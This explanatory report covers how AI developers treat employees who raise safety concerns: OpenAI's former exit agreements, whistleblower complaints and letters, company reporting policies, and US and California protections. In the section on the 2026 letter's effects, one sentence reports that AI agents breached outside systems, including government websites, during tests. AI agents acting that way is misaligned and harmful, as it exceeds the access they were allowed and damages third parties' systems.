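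David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would be shaping the rules to protect itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern has some basis, because a large developer can afford compliance staff more easily than a newcomer, and Anthropic's experience would give it influence over what counts as a good assessment. The proposed waiting period, however, would hold back the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to incumbents by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by having the government, not the companies, choose the evaluators.

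## How AI developers treat employees who raise concerns

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to take back shares worth millions of dollars if they refused. These terms discouraged criticism from former employees, who can usually speak more freely than current staff because the company can no longer fire them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

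In an investigation for *Vox* that began on May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it.

OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, as they work. Employees assumed that vested equity was as safe as wages they had already received. Under the separation letter, however, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, and in two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied, "we're just doing things by the book". People who signed got nothing beyond what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer,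 called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, to exclude him from future tender offers. Private companies arrange these sales so that staff can turn shares into cash, and there may be no other chance to sell for years. He might never have been able to sell his equity, but he would still have owned it, so Sam Altman could accurately say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

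Altman wrote on May 18 that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the threat, and Altman had signed documents in April 2023 that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read these clauses, but people with the authority to remove the terms had left them in place for five years.

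On May 23, within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were employees whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticize.

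In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses banning criticism, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested equity.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with staff. According to the complaint, the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. The SEC bans companies, including private ones, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it.

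In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had agreed each time. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

The SEC has taken no public action against OpenAI over the complaint. It rarely announces that it has closed an investigation, so its silence does not clear the company. The agency still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). OpenAI had already dropped the ban on criticism before the complaint became public, so press coverage probably did more than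 the complaint to change the agreements.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. The group asked AI developers to commit to four things:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
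2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organization.
3. Let staff raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy that October and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its rules in December 2025. The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with the summary of Anthropic's rules in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That summary is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

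| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives a report | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Route around management | The compliance team may send it to the board's safety committee | A report about that officer goes to the company's president |
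| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Protection | No retaliation for reports inside the company or to government | No retaliation for reports under the policy |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees employees a way to take a safety concern past management. At Anthropic, the officer who receives reports of alleged policy violations also helps run the policy in question. Anthropic's president is also part of management and is the chief executive's sister. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether to pass a concern further up.

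OpenAI's compliance staff check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, but they don't have to judge whether the decision was safe. The company states that this check is not a formal investigation. If Robbie Miller had sent his warning about Uber's test cars through a system like this, the compliance team could have found that the managers in charge had knowingly removed the second operator, and closed the matter. It could also have passed the warning to a board committee, which would have been better than what happened at Uber.

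An employee who takes concerns directly to the board may still be disciplined for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said in an interview that the company gave him a formal warning after he sent some directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, but his account would give a cautious colleague reason to hesitate before contacting the board.

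In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. But employees have no appeal and no direct route to the safety committee. It is also unclear whether the promise of no retaliation gives them any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already guarantees.

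AIWI also warns that reporting concerns internally can be risky. It cites figures showing that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, as did 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who had reported internally, but they describe different groups, so this is only a rough indication. Some difference is also unavoidable, because a company can retaliate only if it knows or suspects who complained.

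OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the request about criticism and vested pay. OpenAI dropped the terms at issue, and Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. Both have anonymous reporting channels, but reports go to company staff, not directly to the board or an independent organization. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and its policy mentions protection for going public only in an appendix on European law. No leading developer has publicly agreed to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

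Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, which makes their record harder to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored Google at 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7, well ahead of Meta (2.2) and xAI (1.0). The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The scores predate the publication of Anthropic's policy and the revision of OpenAI's.

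### Lawful but dangerous decisions

When Erika Cheung wrote to a federal regulator about Theranos, she could point to rules that the laboratory was breaking. An AI researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing often has no such rule to cite, because no law specifies how long the tests must last.

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report particular kinds of illegality. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects employees of public companies who report fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it does not cover those who complain only to their employer. Federal government employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. Most private employees in the United States lack that protection, although New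 York law provides a similar one.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) imagines an OpenAI employee who saw the danger before the Hugging Face break-in and told a government agency. It is unclear, the paper concludes, whether the law would have protected that person. The gap in protection is real, though all three authors write as advocates and Koch leads AIWI.

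California's SB 53 partly closed the gap in legal protection for these employees in January 2026. Developers may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Because the law requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an employee can report a broken commitment without having to prove that it could kill anyone, though a vague framework leaves fewer broken commitments to report.

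California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A salesperson or contractor who sees alarming test results may not be covered. The law's catastrophic threshold also excludes many serious harms. A researcher who expects a product to injure 20 people, short of the threshold of more than 50, would need to find some breach of the law to report.

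The law requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update the people who use it every month, and report on the complaints to directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports in its policy, although it may provide them anyway.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Either account could be true, which shows how hard retaliation is to establish. SB 53 would probably not have helped her unless the launch also broke the law, because harm to individual children, however serious, is unlikely to meet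 the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to private AI companies. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed to be protected. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. According to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it.

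In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections. None of these proposals had become law by late August 2026.

### What the 2026 letter changed

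On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted this option in case AI advanced faster than people could understand or control it. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not call for an immediate pause. The letter later reached 1,171 signatures.

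In 2026, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote under his own name that "the world is locked in a deadly race". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing OpenAI for misaligned models, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. In 2024, OpenAI employees had signed a much smaller letter anonymously.

But most of this is not dissent against management. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. It blames competition among companies and countries, and criticizes no specific decision by any of them. An employee who signs a statement alongside the boss takes much less risk than one who says the boss released a model too soon. The letter is good evidence that AI workers can discuss catastrophic risks in public, but weak evidence that they can safely criticize their employer.

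John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI startup Thinking Machines, gave one reason the statement might still matter. He wrote that it would help create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Someone who privately favors a slower pace may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a thousand signatures remove that fear. They also make it harder for an executive to dismiss the worry as a fringe view.

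Within two months, several things happened that the signatories might have hoped for. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about existential risk, after which Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI also pledged to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

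It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the results so far. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same month, and companies later reported that AI agents had breached other outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Those incidents would have put pressure on the companies even without the letter. The main results are also voluntary, so the companies can abandon them if competition gets tougher.

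### Secrecy, and how far to trust insiders

AI developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A stolen model could save a rival or a hostile government years of work, and a public description of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help people exploit the flaw before the company fixes it. Employees can also be wrong or know only some of the facts, and they can't take back what they have published. When OpenAI first published its policy, it said it would continue to distinguish between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose such secrets.

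This argument does not justify OpenAI's old exit terms, which banned even criticism based entirely on public information. It is also a weak objection to reporting concerns to regulators, who routinely handle trade secrets from drug companies and banks. It is strongest as an objection to the request to let people publish confidential information as a last resort.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes technical knowledge that would help someone copy a system from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A statement that managers cut testing from a month to a week gives competitors almost nothing to copy, so companies would lose little by allowing it. A warning that a particular training method makes a model good at designing weapons is harder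 to classify, because it also reveals which method to use.

Insiders' testimony requires as much scrutiny as a company's statements. People who leave after losing an argument may exaggerate, and some go on to work for a competitor. Those who stay or still hold shares have a financial incentive to say too little. OpenAI's staff had this incentive in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board resigned, although many also trusted Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the exit agreement with nearly $2 million of equity at stake. His willingness to risk the money is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been mistaken.

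AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It lists only six people who eventually put their names to their disclosures, over a much longer period. The anonymous cases may mean that employees don't trust their companies' internal channels. But the public may never hear about a problem that a company fixes after an internal complaint, so a count of leaks can't show how often the channels work. An anonymous source's motives are also harder to judge.

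Specific claims are the most useful because others can check them. The 2024 letter described no particular incident, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what its signatories had left out. Kokotajlo's accusation that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" is hard to test, but he also told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using the model there, then confirmed that it had done so and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.
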